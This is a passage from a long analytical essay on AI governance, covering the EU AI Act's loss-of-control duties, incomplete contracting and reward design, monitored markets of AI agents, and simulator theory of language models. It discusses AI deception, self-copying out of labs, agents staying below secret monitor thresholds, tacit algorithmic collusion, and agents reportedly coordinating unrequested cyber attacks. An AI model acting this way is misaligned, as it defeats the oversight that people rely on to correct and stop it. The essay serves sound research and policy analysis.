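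The Digital Omnibus added a ban on "nudification" apps, which raised the same problem with purpose because an image generator built for advertising may also undress people in photographs. The ban therefore covers systems intended to do this, and also systems where it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent.

### Loss of control in the code of practice

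Under Recital 6 of the Act, AI should "serve as a tool for people". Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk that fit this description poorly, including models that copy themselves or train other models.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July, goes further by listing four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI, was one of its chairs. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its possible sources include misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking, which brings the code close to Ngo's second species argument.

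Unlike a saw, which is dangerous when somebody uses it, a model could be dangerous in the laboratory, before it has any customers, if it deceives its testers or copies itself to another server. The code therefore moves some checks earlier. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, signatories have to assess risks at each major decision, which can include a large training run as well as a release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a cycle in which the company identifies a risk, estimates how likely and severe it is, and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and starts again. Samwald and colleagues also count a model that secretly copies itself out of the company's systems, along with dishonest staff, among the insider threats that the company's security has to cover.

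The law itself still depends on placing on the market, but the phrase now covers more than sales. The European Commission (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses that affect nobody else's rights are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. A developer that lets only its own staff use its strongest model may therefore have placed it on the market without selling anything.

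The code's procedure still resembles the hiring company's self-assessment, but it is weaker. The hiring company can at least count whom its tool shortlists, while there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to escaping control. The code is also voluntary, although companies that don't sign it must still meet the Act's duties in some other way. Following the code shows how a company intends to comply but, unlike following a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for standards for general-purpose models.

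### The duties in force in December 2026

In December 2026 the Act's main duties apply to the developers of the most advanced models, but not yet to the company with the nursing tool.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the bans; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
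| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; enforcement of the model duties, with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

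The rules for hiring tools were due in August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission wanted to delay them, and the Omnibus delayed them, mainly because the harmonised standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. So the part of the Act that most resembles ordinary product law is late partly because product law relies on standards. Standards for products such as kettles draw on decades of experience with accidents, and there is no comparable experience with software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs.

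The delay may last longer for some products. If the nursing tool goes on sale before 2 December 2027, the company can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. That gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. Hospitals that are public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, though existing discrimination and data-protection law applies throughout.

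Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone worried about biased hiring would object that it demands too little, but extra time doesn't resolve either objection.

### Whether the EU's powers explain the product approach

In June 2021, seven weeks after the Commission proposed the Act, the European Parliament's research service published a short briefing for lawmakers on the influence of metaphors. Boucher (2021), in *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, warned that metaphors open some ways of thinking and close others. The word "intelligence" may tempt people to give software tasks it can't do, and then to blame the machine instead of whoever delegated the task. Boucher also described the draft Act's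 grouping of such different techniques into one law as "testament to the power of the AI metaphor in policy".

Lawmakers may not have read Boucher's briefing, and there is little sign that they followed it. Boucher criticised the term "trustworthy" AI for making software sound human, yet the Act's first recital promotes trustworthy AI. The Act makes providers and deployers answerable for what their systems do, as Boucher would want, but product law does that anyway. Boucher also wrote of "AI tools" without treating "tool" as a metaphor, whereas Maas's later review lists both "tool" and "product" as metaphors.

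The product approach may owe more to the EU's legal powers than to any metaphor. The EU can pass laws only where its treaties allow it to, and they contain no general power over AI safety. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national rules so that goods and services can cross borders. Lawmakers therefore had to write the Act as a law about the internal market, however they thought of AI. Recital 3 of the Act justifies this legal basis on the grounds that different national AI rules could fragment the market. For certain police uses of AI, such as remote biometric identification, the Act also relies on Article 16 of the treaty, which covers personal data.

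This is a strong explanation, and it fits recital 6, where "tool" describes what AI should be rather than what it is. But Article 114 did not require conformity assessments. The EU based its Digital Services Act on the same article, and that law does not use CE marks. It requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, much as the AI Act's general-purpose chapter requires of model providers.

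Existing law explains part of the remaining choice. The EU already had safety procedures for medical devices and lifts, and a separate procedure for the AI inside them would have made little sense. Hiring and credit scoring had no such procedure, but lawmakers chose to treat these decisions about people as products with safety files. The description of AI as a product could have influenced them, though convenience would also explain the choice.

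The treaties did not change between 2021 and 2024, and lawmakers kept most of the product vocabulary. But they added duties based on what a model can do, probably because general-purpose models had become too important to leave out.

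## AI as an institution and the case for governance

Markets and civil services can do serious harm, and societies control them with laws, courts and professional rules rather than product safety certification. People who describe AI as an institution want to control it in similar ways, but they mean different things by the description. Some compare a large language model with a market or a bureaucracy, because all three summarise what many people know. Others see AI as a holder of power that needs checks, as governments do. Still others think of AI agents as parties to contracts and traders in markets.

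### What a price leaves out

Suppose frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop. The price of beans rises, and a café owner in Leeds orders less coffee without hearing about the frost. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this was the great strength of markets. But a price is a lossy summary, so nobody can work back from it to all the facts behind it. The café owner can't tell from the price alone whether frost, a strike or a speculator raised it.

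Prices leave out some facts. Farrell and colleagues give the example of carbon emissions, which market prices may not reflect until a government taxes them. Before 2008, central banks similarly reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where the crisis was building.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a job-application letter draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgement of the people who rated the model's answers during training. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call AI a social technology because it creates such relationships between people, even though users feel that they are dealing only with a machine. They want researchers to ask which details each summary of other people's work discards, and who gains or loses as a result.

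People with unusual problems are likely to be served badly, because training favours models that do well on average. Suppose that 95 per cent of benefit claims are routine and 5 per cent are unusual. One model decides 96 per cent of the routine claims and 40 per cent of the unusual ones correctly, or 93.2 per cent overall. Another decides 92 per cent and 80 per cent correctly, or 91.4 per cent overall. The first model is better on average, although it gets most of the unusual claims wrong.

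Human officials also make mistakes with unusual claims, but they can use a strange case to improve their understanding of a policy. Farrell and Shalizi quote research from 2019 which found that an algorithm instead applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with great confidence. The difference is smaller for the language models of 2026, which can reason about a strange case if they notice it is strange. But a model that summarises 10,000 public comments may still leave out the one comment about a problem nobody else had thought of.

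Summaries also give people something to exploit. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators, who bought grain from farmers and stored it, learned to mix better and worse grain. Suppose the top grade requires a score of 80. An elevator owner can buy a bushel that scores 70 at the lower price, mix it with one that scores 90, and sell both as top grade. The farmer who grew the better grain gets nothing extra for it. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect people who lose out from AI to have the same trouble, because it is often unclear what a neural network ignores.

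### The institutions that grew up around print and banking

Earlier societies found ways to limit the damage from their summaries and media without first having to decide whether newspapers or banks have minds. Libel law lets people sue a newspaper that defames them, which gives editors a reason to check a story before they print it. Peer review makes experts examine a scientific paper before a journal lends it authority. Deposit insurance assures savers that the government will repay them, so they have no reason to withdraw their money just because others might, and a rumour is less likely to ruin a sound bank.

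Farrell and colleagues stress that people campaigned for such institutions and had to keep revising them, often after a disaster. For example, the United States introduced national deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed.

Farrell and Shalizi propose a research programme rather than an equivalent of deposit insurance for AI, but their discussion of bureaucracy does suggest some policies. Many enthusiasts expect AI agents to replace officials who distort their leaders' orders. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials also have to choose between goals that nobody can measure on one scale. The US Work Projects Administration, for example, had to balance immediate help for the unemployed against spending that would revive the economy. An algorithm can maximise a weighted sum of the two, but someone must first make the political decision of how to weight them.

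AI also would not end the struggle between leaders and subordinates over information. In Maoist China, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. More recently, Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, so officials have manipulated the growth figures. If the leaders asked a language model for assessments instead, officials could write flattering documents for the model to read. A government that followed this argument would keep several independent sources of information and give local officials some freedom to overrule the model.

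### The analogy trap

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want governments to stop treating AI as a technology like earlier ones. The gorilla in their title is AI, after the proverbial 800-pound gorilla that is powerful enough to do as it likes, whereas in Russell's "gorilla problem" humans risk ending up in the gorillas' position. They argue that policymakers are caught in an "analogy trap", in which regulators liken something new to something they already have rules for, and those rules then determine which harms they see.

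| Analogy | Rules it suggests | What the rules miss, according to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Product or general-purpose technology | Safety requirements that depend on use | Control that developers gain before anyone chooses a use |
| Online platform | Content moderation and data protection | Effects on public debate as a whole, beyond the rights of single users |
| Critical infrastructure | Testing and certification in advance | Systems whose risks nobody can list in advance |
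| Industrial revolution | Investment in chips and talent | Harm to individuals and communities |

They see the same confusion in cryptocurrency law. American authorities have treated digital assets as property for tax, as commodities for trading, and in some cases as securities.

But overlapping rules aren't always a sign of confusion. A lorry is a product, a taxable asset and a vehicle whose driver needs a licence, and these rules work without a theory of what a lorry really is. The replacement Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose is also an analogy. They want to treat some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises, much as the law came to treat companies as actors without supposing they had souls.

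They count something as an actor if others adjust their behaviour to it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. An automated fraud detector meets this test if a bank freezes a customer's account whenever the detector raises an alarm. A market does not, because it has no identifiable centre that makes decisions. Farrell and colleagues' comparison of AI to markets would therefore imply that AI is not an actor.

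The test seems too easy to pass. Drivers adjust their behaviour to a traffic light, treat red as an order and can't lawfully ignore it, but nobody thinks the light holds power over them, because that power belongs to the people who programmed it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that traffic lights don't learn or give opaque judgements, and they list opacity among the qualities of AI actors. But their argument would then depend largely on opacity, and a city could use an opaque system to time its lights without giving up responsibility for the traffic.

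### A division of powers for AI

In this account, actors have five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (control of data and information), narrative (influence on how people interpret that information), authoritative and physical. Each actor can check the others. People can refuse to use an AI system, the state can ban it or require a kill switch, and the company that owns it can limit its abilities.

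The examples of AI checking people, companies and states are harms, such as manipulating prices, eroding people's attention and undermining governments through misinformation. They are not checks like a president's veto, which a constitution grants for a good reason. These harms are good reasons for all three to hold power over AI, but not for granting AI a share of power.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a design that borrows from James Madison, who helped to divide power in the United States between the federal government and the states. They would spread some powers widely by letting communities refuse an AI system after an assessment of its likely effects, and by having public, private and open-source developers compete. People could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and any authority given to an AI system would expire unless someone renewed it.

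Central bodies would guard against larger failures. Independent regulators could compel companies to hand over evidence, and whoever deployed an AI system would have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people it affected. The law could bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing and asylum. Governments would also build their own AI systems so that they didn't depend entirely on companies.

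One of their examples shows why such rules might help. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign A-level grades. The algorithm relied on schools' past results and marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government went back to teachers' assessments. If teachers had been able to override individual grades, they could have corrected some of the mistakes before pupils received their results.

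The same example counts against calling the algorithm an actor. The government chose to use it and then to drop it, so voters knew whom to blame. Ministers would have found it easier to avoid blame if people had regarded the algorithm as a separate holder of power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave open who should be liable when AI causes harm, which is a serious gap in a theory of checks and balances. They do recognise the danger of "governance theater", in which committees multiply but decisions stall.

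Nearly all of these proposals bind people, companies and governments. A legislature could adopt them while thinking of AI as a tool, just as it can regulate guns without regarding them as members of society.

### Paying an agent for one task out of two

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the reward used to train an AI with the contract that sets a worker's pay. A complete contract would state the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists have long accepted that people can hardly ever write one. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't enforce a term if they can't verify the facts. AI designers face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard faulty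 rewards, such as the score that sent the boat in circles, as normal and largely unavoidable.

Rewards for work that is easy to measure can make matters worse. Suppose that a company gives an AI agent ten hours of computing a day to deal with customers' complaints. The agent spends c hours closing complaints and k hours checking that its answers are right. In pounds, a day's work is worth

60√c + 80√k

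to the company. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task adds less than the hour before. The best split is 3.6 hours of closing and 6.4 hours of checking, which is worth about £316. But the company can count closed complaints, while it has no record of the mistakes that checking prevents. If it rewards only closed complaints, the agent spends all ten hours on them and the day's work is worth about £190.

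Now suppose the company finds a rough measure of checking, which picks up a quarter of the value of checking. If it adds this to the full reward for closing, the agent maximises 60√c + 20√k. It spends nine hours closing complaints and one hour checking, and the work is worth £260. The company can do better by cutting the reward for closing to a quarter as well, even though it can measure closing accurately. The agent then maximises 15√c + 20√k, which has the same best split as the company's own formula, and the work is worth £316 again.

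The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached this conclusion about human workers in 1991. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend too much time on test practice, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the idea to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but they will find it hard to reward it for helping traffic to flow, so they may have to limit the reward for speed. In the example, though, the company can tell how far to cut the other reward only if it knows that its measure misses three quarters of the value of checking.

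### How law and norms fill the gaps

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because the parties don't rely on the written terms alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker on the same terms walks round it. If the worker broke the vase, the employer might deduct its cost or dismiss them, other employers might hear about it, and the worker would probably feel bad. Lawyers say the contract has an implied term against breaking things.

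Designers can't solve the problem by adding "never break a vase" to the reward. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, most people would want the worker to ignore the vase. If the vase is sacred to the patients, they might not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI to predict what the community around it would condemn, and to count that as a cost. In a simple version, the AI would maximise

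task reward − λ × P(the community would judge the action wrong),

where λ sets how much disapproval matters. Suppose that walking round the vase costs the robot 2 points in lost time, and λ is 10. If the robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that people would condemn it for breaking the vase, breaking it costs 9 points, so it walks round. In the medical emergency the chance might be 10 per cent, and the robot would go straight on.

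The first half of this programme has advanced a long way since 2018. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text about what people approve and condemn, and most could explain why a worker should avoid the vase. But a model can predict disapproval without the prediction affecting what it does. It also matters what the AI predicts. If it counts only the punishment it expects, it has no reason to protect the vase when nobody would find out who broke it, but it still has a reason if it counts how people would judge the action if they knew everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield lean towards the second approach because they doubt that penalties such as damages or lost business would carry over to machines, and they suggest an artificial counterpart of guilt instead.

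Communities also disagree about what is wrong. People settle hard cases in court, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI will need special legal institutions to settle such cases.

### Markets made of AI agents

An agent with a well-designed reward may still cause harm when it deals with thousands of others. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally capable by itself. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could ask a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends. Companies have a financial reason to use cheap specialists instead of a frontier model. Developers who tested each agent separately might miss what the group could do.

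New Savanna (2025) quotes a post by Séb Krier, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the proposal. Krier writes that the way people talk about future AI, sometimes as a different species, "feels like a category error", and that "agents can still be tools". Farrell and Shalizi also call the species description a category error, but they criticise an earlier paper on AI and government that Krier co-wrote. So people who reject the species frame for similar reasons can still disagree about how AI will affect institutions.

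*Distributional AGI Safety* builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which sorts markets of AI agents by whether someone designed them and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy. Without deliberate action, such markets are likely to emerge unplanned, with effects that spread easily. Tomašev and colleagues want to design them in advance, with four layers of defence: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and external regulation.

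The market rules would make harmful behaviour expensive. Every agent would have an identity traceable to a legal owner. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee, because the extra material would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent can gain £200 by cheating, and overseers catch one cheat in four. If the agent keeps the £200 even when caught, the bond has to exceed £800 before cheating loses money on average. The bond deters an agent only if the agent cares about losing money, or if its owner does and can control it.

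Circuit breakers would first raise costs for a few agents or slow them down, and in an emergency would pause all non-essential activity. An agent that knew the exact thresholds could stay just below them, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds secret, as financial auditors do. Monitors would also have to look for collusion that involves no messages, because pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching each other's prices. Insurers outside the market could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them, which would keep those agents out of the market.

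Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a market like this may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators would watch transactions between agents instead of trying to align one opaque mind. This is plausible for fraud or runaway trading, where the problem is visible in the transactions. It is less convincing where agents exchange millions of messages whose purpose is hard to judge.

The four layers also need to fail independently, as Tomašev and colleagues recognise. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten and the failures are unrelated, one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if the agents, monitors and AI judges all run on the same model, and one dangerous event in 20 exploits a flaw they share, the four layers together will miss at least one in 20.

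The proposal still requires work on individual agents, since its second layer needs each one to be aligned and easy to interrupt. It also creates a new target, because whoever controls the register of identities and the power to freeze accounts controls the market. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a powerful company, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take over both.

### Are models agents in the making?

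Farrell and Shalizi think it is "a category error" to expect large models to grow into agents with their own motives. Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) more bluntly denies that language models have beliefs or goals, or that they reason or plan, and compares fear of uncontrollable AI to nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

A category error is a claim that could not be true, such as that Tuesday weighs two kilos. It is too strong to call describing AI systems as agents a category error, because Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle be an agent. Whether a given system is one then depends on what it does.

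By 2026, some systems did much of what Farrell and colleagues expect of an agent. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and that they could now complete large, long tasks. When an agent runs a test, reads the error message, gives up its first explanation and tries another, it is revising its picture of the world in response to evidence, at least while the task lasts. There is less evidence that agents design new goals of their own. They constantly set themselves smaller goals, but these usually serve a user's instruction. Bengio reports incidents that are closer to what the definition requires, in which agents coordinated on cyber attacks that nobody had requested.

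Shalizi answers that asking a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. Even if that is right, it matters less once other software executes the text, because a command to delete a database has the same effect whether or not anything intended it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, accepts that this "agentic turn" makes AI critics' task more complex, because companies now sell systems that build things and take action as well as produce text.

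In 2026, AI systems also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell's essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, presents language models "less as discoverers than as mechanisms of cultural transmission", which is hard to reconcile with these results. The models learned their methods from human mathematicians, but there were no existing proofs of these conjectures for them to copy.

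The essay doubted that models could discover much, mainly because they don't learn from contact with physical reality, as a child does by experimenting. Mathematics doesn't require that contact. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on whether its proofs succeed. Shalizi allowed for this in a footnote, noting that developers can deliberately train a model to depart from its source text and calling the possibilities "huge". The more training rewards success rather than resemblance to human writing, the less a model is like a card catalogue. But finding a proof is weaker evidence of agency than completing a long task, because a system could find proofs without wanting anything outside mathematics.

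Farrell and Shalizi also cite research finding that language models become "hot messes" the longer they reason, which would make them bad at pursuing a plan. But agents now finish long tasks, which suggests that any such incoherence is often manageable. Incoherence also wouldn't make an agent safe, since a confused agent with access to a bank's computers can do a lot of damage.

AI can be described as both a social technology and an agent. A company is a social technology that coordinates thousands of people, but it also acts, for example by signing contracts and polluting rivers. Similarly, a language model can be a lossy summary of human writing and, once it has tools and a task, part of an agent. Farrell and Shalizi's questions about who loses from the summary are still worth asking, but answering them wouldn't tell us what the agent might do.

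### When a single system is dangerous

Institutions mostly restrain those who need something from other people. A company obeys a court because it wants to keep its customers, its licence and its bank account. An AI agent that has to rent computers and pay for services is in a similar position, so bonds and identity checks give others some leverage over it. Others would have much less leverage over an agent that could steal what it needed.

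*The Digital Gorilla* quotes an old complaint that companies have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". The law can still seize a company's assets and punish its directors. For AI, it can penalise the owner, which works as long as the owner can still control the system.

Libel law and deposit insurance are less encouraging precedents for governing AI, because societies often built such institutions after something had gone wrong. A country can reform its banks after a crash, but reform would come too late if it had permanently lost control of AI. If that possibility is taken seriously, the rules need to be in place before the first failure, and they have to be written without the experience that shaped earlier ones.

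However, a system can be dangerous without being a rival agent. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes markets and bureaucracies as monsters that people have grown used to, vast systems that can crush individuals without intending to. The false harvest figures could cause a famine without any official wanting one. An AI system that decided how to distribute food could make a similar mistake without having goals of its own. Independent inspections of the harvest might prevent this, but secure hardware would not.

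Governance acts on the people around an AI system, even when the danger comes from what the system can do by itself. Law can settle who may start a training run, who sees the results of safety tests and who has the authority to stop the work. A company facing competition has reasons to keep a bad result quiet, but a regulator with the power to demand records could find it and order the company to shut the system down. The regulator could not make the system honest, and the order would not stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

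## Language models as simulators and the control of what they simulate

Straight after pretraining, a language model continues a text as its apparent author would, whether that is a scientist giving a lecture or a swindler writing a letter. It was therefore odd to expect honesty from the language models of 2022. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous janus argued that AI safety had no good name for such systems and that the existing names misled people.

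Four categories of AI, taken largely from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, are agents, genies, oracles and tools. An agent pursues a goal of its own accord. A genie carries out a command and waits for another, an oracle answers questions truthfully, and a tool does the particular job its makers designed it for. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that janus mostly wrote about, could imitate all four but was none of them. It might respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. It repeated common mistakes, which an oracle would avoid, and it had no single job. It would plan a smuggler's route across a border as readily as the guards' search, so it was hard to say that it had a goal of its own.

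janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Physics governs a student who is sitting an exam, but if the student gets a question wrong, nobody concludes that physics is bad at algebra. Another student, under the same laws, may get it right. The simulator is likewise the learned rule that extends a text, and the characters in the text, which janus called simulacra, are what the rule produces. Knowledge and goals belong to the characters, so a poor answer may show only that the prompt called up a poor student.

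This matters for safety because the usual argument that AIs will seek power is about agents. In pretraining, the algorithm scores each prediction only against existing text, regardless of what the prediction might lead to. It therefore doesn't reward a model for making later text easier to predict or for resisting shutdown. But a model that predicts well can simulate agents with any goals. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) gives the example of a story's hero, for whom such a model will supply enemies because stories have them, however much they harm the hero. Bereska and Gavves conclude that alignment research should turn to the simulated characters and to the agents that developers create by training a predictor further.

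### How a prompt changes the prediction

Suppose that every text has a hidden author a. The chance that the next word is w, after a text x, is then

P(w | x) = Σ P(a | x) × P(w | a, x),

where the sum runs over all possible authors. The first term is the author's weight, and Bayes' theorem gives it:

P(a | x) ∝ P(a) × P(x | a).

An author has a high weight if they are common in the training data and likely to have written the text so far.

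*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) tests this idea on an artificial encyclopaedia. Three types of author contributed equally, two with coherent beliefs and one without, and each article had a single author. A neural network trained on the whole encyclopaedia then generated new articles. Of these, 31 per cent fitted the first type, 33 per cent the second, and 36 per cent only the third. Most of the generated articles were therefore consistent with a coherent set of beliefs, even though the network had no single set.

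A prompt changes the weight the model gives to each possible author of a text. For example, a medical question might come from a textbook writer, a novelist or a forum user. Using invented numbers, a reference list appears above the question 40 per cent of the time if the author is a textbook writer and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. A character with an IQ of 9,000 appears in 1 in 100 texts by novelists, 1 in 1,000 forum posts and 1 in 10,000 textbooks.

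| Author | Answers truthfully | Weight at first | Weight after a reference list | Weight after an IQ of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook writer | 95% | 10% | 82% | 0.3% |
| Forum poster | 60% | 60% | 12% | 17% |
| Novelist | 30% | 30% | 6% | 83% |
| **Chance of a true answer** | | 55% | 87% | 35% |

The last column is based on an observation in Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023). People had found that models answered better if the prompt described a clever and honest character. But extravagant praise mostly occurs in fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes, so it can make the answers worse. Adding that the story is definitely true doesn't help, because a novelist could have written that too.

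Nardo is better known for claiming that a polite chatbot may be a rude character who is pretending. Nardo expected long conversations to end in rudeness, because one rude reply rules out the sincere character, while polite replies never quite rule out the pretender. The formula doesn't support this prediction. If the pretender starts with a weight of 5 per cent and is rude in one reply in ten, twenty polite replies reduce its weight to about 0.6 per cent. If the model's predictions follow the formula and nothing the user writes favours either character, rudeness will appear in at most 5 per cent of conversations, however long they are. Microsoft's Bing chatbot did turn hostile in early 2023, but a more likely explanation is that users provoked it, since their messages also change the weights.

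Some recent evidence suggests that the weight a model places on different characters shifts as it processes text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gave to text in a role's voice under a prompt that matched the role and under an ordinary prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, the model gave the opening words much lower probabilities, but the gap in the running average narrowed over the next several dozen tokens. This would happen if weight moved from the default assistant to the role, but also if the model merely picked up the style, so the result doesn't show that the model represents authors.

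### Choosing what to condition on

If the prompt selects the author, people can try to get safe and useful work from a model by describing a situation in which a trustworthy author would have written it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worked out what this would take with a very powerful predictor, using alignment research as their sample task. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the research group ARC, it wrote an introduction promising a full solution. The introduction didn't contain a solution either, but the model was now predicting a different kind of document.

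Hubinger and colleagues compare the collection of training data to a camera pointed at the world. People can condition the model only on what the camera could record. They can supply a news report of a discovery, but not the fact that the discovery was made. The model's prediction then depends on what sort of world would most probably have produced the report. Some possible mistakes are harmless. For example, "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" might be an April Fool's joke. Labelling all training documents with their true dates and web addresses would help the model distinguish such a joke from a real textbook.

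The central worry is that the most probable author of the requested text is a dangerous AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by great human players in 1990, but by computers in 2022. Asking a model for excellent research could similarly make AIs more probable authors than humans, and some of those AIs might be hostile.

Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to humans publishing a full solution to alignment within a year, and one in 1,000 to a misaligned superintelligence existing and publishing a fake solution to manipulate people. If someone conditions the predictor on seeing a solution, the odds are ten to one that the misaligned AI wrote it, so the predictor will mostly produce what that AI is likely to write.

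A predictor that imitates a malign superintelligence can do harm even if it is neither hostile nor superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who is trying to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust. A weak predictor would imitate such an AI badly, so the danger grows with the predictor's ability. The strategy may also be circular, because it works only if misaligned AIs are unlikely, which is when people need it least.

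Most of the proposed remedies try to make a human author more probable. The prompt could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or one where enough safety researchers survive a nuclear war to keep working for a long time without the risk of another AI. But a superintelligence that already exists could fake any such evidence. Conditioning therefore can't push the probability of a hostile author below the probability the predictor assigns to such an AI existing now. In the example, asking for anything less likely than one in 1,000 would be risky.

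Researchers could stay above this limit by splitting a problem into many modest requests. But they couldn't feed each answer into the next request, because a year's research is less plausible if it appears overnight. The risk also grows with the number of requests. If each request independently has a one in 1,000 chance of simulating a hostile author, a thousand requests will produce one such author on average.

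Another remedy is to remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI. A single missed document would contradict that lesson, and a superintelligence could still manipulate humans into writing what it wanted. Hubinger and colleagues also doubted that accepting only machine-checked proofs would be enough, because people can't state most of what they want from AI as a theorem, though mathematics has since turned out to be a large exception.

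They also discuss forecasts that come true because people act on them, the same problem Scientist AI faces when it forecasts a bank run. Telling the predictor that nobody will read its forecast only partly solves this, because other AIs may still predict what the forecast would have been and act on that. They therefore prefer to condition the predictor on a world with no powerful AIs.

Even careful conditioning is limited to the best work that any conceivable group of humans could do, because only an AI could have written anything better. Hubinger and colleagues nonetheless considered conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

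### Role-play without claims about the inside

Hubinger and colleagues treat a model as if it infers the world behind a text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) avoids claims about what happens inside the model. It describes a chatbot as playing a part, so that people can discuss the chatbot's apparent deception or self-awareness without treating it as human. The prompt introduces the part, and the conversation can change it.

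The chatbot is closer to an improviser than to an actor with a script, as the game of twenty questions shows. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may pick nothing and just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. Shanahan and colleagues think its character is likewise a range of possibilities that each reply narrows.

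They use role-play to explain false statements too. A model whose training data ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022 may report that France are the champions. They think it is playing a well-informed person from 2018, rather than lying or being sincerely mistaken. On their account a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", so users who coax threats out of one haven't uncovered its real self.

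The idea that a chatbot is playing a character is only mildly reassuring, because a chatbot that plays the rogue AI of science fiction and has access to email will send real emails. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between acting and pretending to act then starts to look unimportant. Their account is still of practical use because it directs attention to the characters in the training data and the conversations that bring them out.

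### What the word "simulator" adds

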